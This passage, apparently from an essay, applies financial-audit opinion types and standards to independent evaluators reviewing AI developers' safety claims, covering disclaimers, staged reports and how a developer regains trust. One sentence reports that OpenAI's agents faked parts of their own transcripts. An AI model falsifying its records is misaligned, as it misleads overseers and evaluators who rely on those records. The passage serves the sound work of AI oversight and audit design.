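| Adverse | The errors are material and pervasive | The claim is false. Ordinary users can get past the safeguards. |
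| Disclaimer | The evidence is insufficient, and what it might hide could be material and pervasive | We can't say whether the claim is true, because we couldn't see the monitoring logs. |

If management limits what the auditor can examine, and the gap is likely to affect the opinion, the auditor first asks management to remove the limit. If management refuses, the auditor normally tells the people who oversee management and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is none, the auditor qualifies the opinion. When the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor instead withdraws from the audit or, if that isn't possible, disclaims an opinion. The report has to explain why the evidence was missing.

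In extremely rare cases, the IAASB requires a disclaimer even when the auditor has enough evidence about each separate uncertainty, because the uncertainties might interact. Such disclaimers should be much more common with AI, where a claim may depend on dozens of components that could fail together.

Before a release, a disclaimer should usually lead to the same recommendation as an adverse opinion, though readers could easily mistake it for a mild verdict. An evaluator who has learned almost nothing still has roughly the doubt they started with, which will rarely be below 2%.

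Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite ISA 705 as a precedent, but that standard is milder. Under it, the auditor qualifies the opinion, disclaims one or withdraws, rather than finding that the accounts are wrong. An AI evaluator can combine the two approaches by disclaiming an opinion on the claim and recording the unexplained refusal as evidence against the developer's candour.

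The revised fraud standard applies to financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so auditors of a calendar-year company will first apply it to 2027. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has set the same starting date for the March 2026 revision of its version, *ISA (UK) 240*. The revised text still refers auditors to ISA 580 and ISA 705, whose current edition took effect in 2016. The IAASB is accepting comments until 15 December 2026 on changes to three related rules on audit evidence, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final versions for late 2027.

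### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the agreed accounting rules that financial auditors apply, or of their established ways to judge which errors are material. Brundage and colleagues note that there are no universally accepted criteria for auditing advanced AI that are detailed enough to use, and no consensus on how large a change in a model should trigger a new review. Two careful evaluators could therefore hold a developer to different standards and give different opinions on the same evidence.

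Accounts also mainly describe a past period, while a safety claim is a prediction about how a model will behave, often when people are trying to misuse it. An auditor can check a company's bank balance with the bank, but an AI evaluator who doubts a training record seldom has anyone outside the company to ask. Even honest managers can mislead an evaluator if they vouch for records that the model has falsified. OpenAI's agents, for example, faked parts of their own transcripts.

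In its May 2026 review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its evidence. None of the four opinions covers that combination, so an AI evaluator needs to give separate verdicts on the claim and on the developer's argument for it.

An auditor's refusal to give an opinion usually has consequences that an AI evaluator's doesn't. Outside review of AI is mostly voluntary, so a developer can often release its model anyway. If the evaluator withdraws, the public may lose its only independent source of information, so it will often be better for the evaluator to stay and publish a disclaimer.

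### What each stage's report should contain

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. In a staged review, the report also has to show what has changed since the last one. The table gives entries from an invented report on the cyber claim of 20 March.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim checked | "The model does not give novices significant help with cyberattacks." |
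| Verdict on the claim | Qualified: supported, except for users with stolen copies |
| Confidence | 95% (odds of 18 to 1), up from 86% at the last stage |
| Verdict on the developer's argument | Inadequate without our own test |
| Reliance on the developer | We no longer accept figures that we haven't checked |
| Changes since the last stage | The model passed our test. The wording of the claim is the same. |
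| Not checked | Monitoring logs (refused), attacks lasting more than a day (no time) |
| Recommendation | Release to vetted customers only |
| Reopen if | The model gains new tools, a novice completes a real attack, or we find another wrong figure |

The report should explain why each unchecked item was not checked. ISA 705 distinguishes between gaps caused by events outside the company's control, by the nature or timing of the auditor's work, and by limits that management imposed. Only the last kind can reveal much about the developer's candour.

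Each condition for reopening a verdict should describe an event that somebody will notice and identify the claim it affects. "If circumstances change materially" is too vague, because the developer and the evaluator can disagree about whether a change is material. The evaluator should also ask the developer for notice of planned changes, since an outsider may not learn about a new tool until customers are using it.

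The report's emphasis will vary with the stage. When reviewing a draft, the evaluator should list the evidence still needed before release. After release, the evaluator should state whether the model can stay on the market and, if so, whether it needs new restrictions. After an incident, the evaluator should list every reopened claim, including those later confirmed.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board receive the full report and that the company publish a summary the auditor confirms is fair. They also want the record to include the company's objections, where appropriate, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. Earlier reports should stay public, as METR's original reviews have, because readers who see only the latest verdict can't judge whether a developer's candour has improved.

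### How a developer can regain trust

A year without a new scandal is weak evidence that a developer has become more candid. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a developer is candid at 27%, and nobody checks the developer's reports for a year. The chance of a year without a scandal is 95% for a candid developer and 85% for one that reports selectively, because outsiders seldom discover what it leaves out. If no scandal emerges, the evaluator should raise the 27% estimate only to 29%.

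A disclosure counts for much more when the developer reveals something damaging to itself that the evaluator probably wouldn't have discovered. If the probabilities are the same as for Anthropic's July disclosure (0.9 for a candid developer and 0.3 for a selective one), one such disclosure raises confidence that the developer is candid from 27% to 53%, and a second, unrelated one raises it to 77%.

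Regular checks can also rebuild trust, though slowly. The evaluator might check every important figure at first, then move to random checks after a long run of correct ones. The run should be long because even 30 correct figures in a row are consistent with an error rate of almost 10%. It should also include some figures that were awkward for the developer to report.

The developer can shorten the process by fixing whatever caused the false statement. The IAASB's list of what auditors may consider after a fraud includes whether the company's investigation was objective and competent, and whether its remedies dealt with the root cause. If a safety report was wrong because the product team could edit it, moving that power to someone else is better evidence than an apology. The developer could also give the evaluator direct access to the original records, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust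 the developer as much.

Auditing has become stricter about long relationships. In a fact sheet on its revised fraud standard, the IAASB reports that it removed wording that could weaken auditors' scepticism. A comparison of the two editions by ciferi identifies this wording as a reference to the auditor's past experience of management's honesty. AI evaluators can still consider a developer's record, but they should count only the parts that somebody checked, because years of friendly meetings can make a developer seem honest without testing whether it is.

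Regained trust applies only to new statements. If a developer was misleading evaluators in March and had reformed by December, its March figures are no more reliable than before. The evaluator should mark every claim that still depends on those figures as unsupported until someone checks or replaces them.
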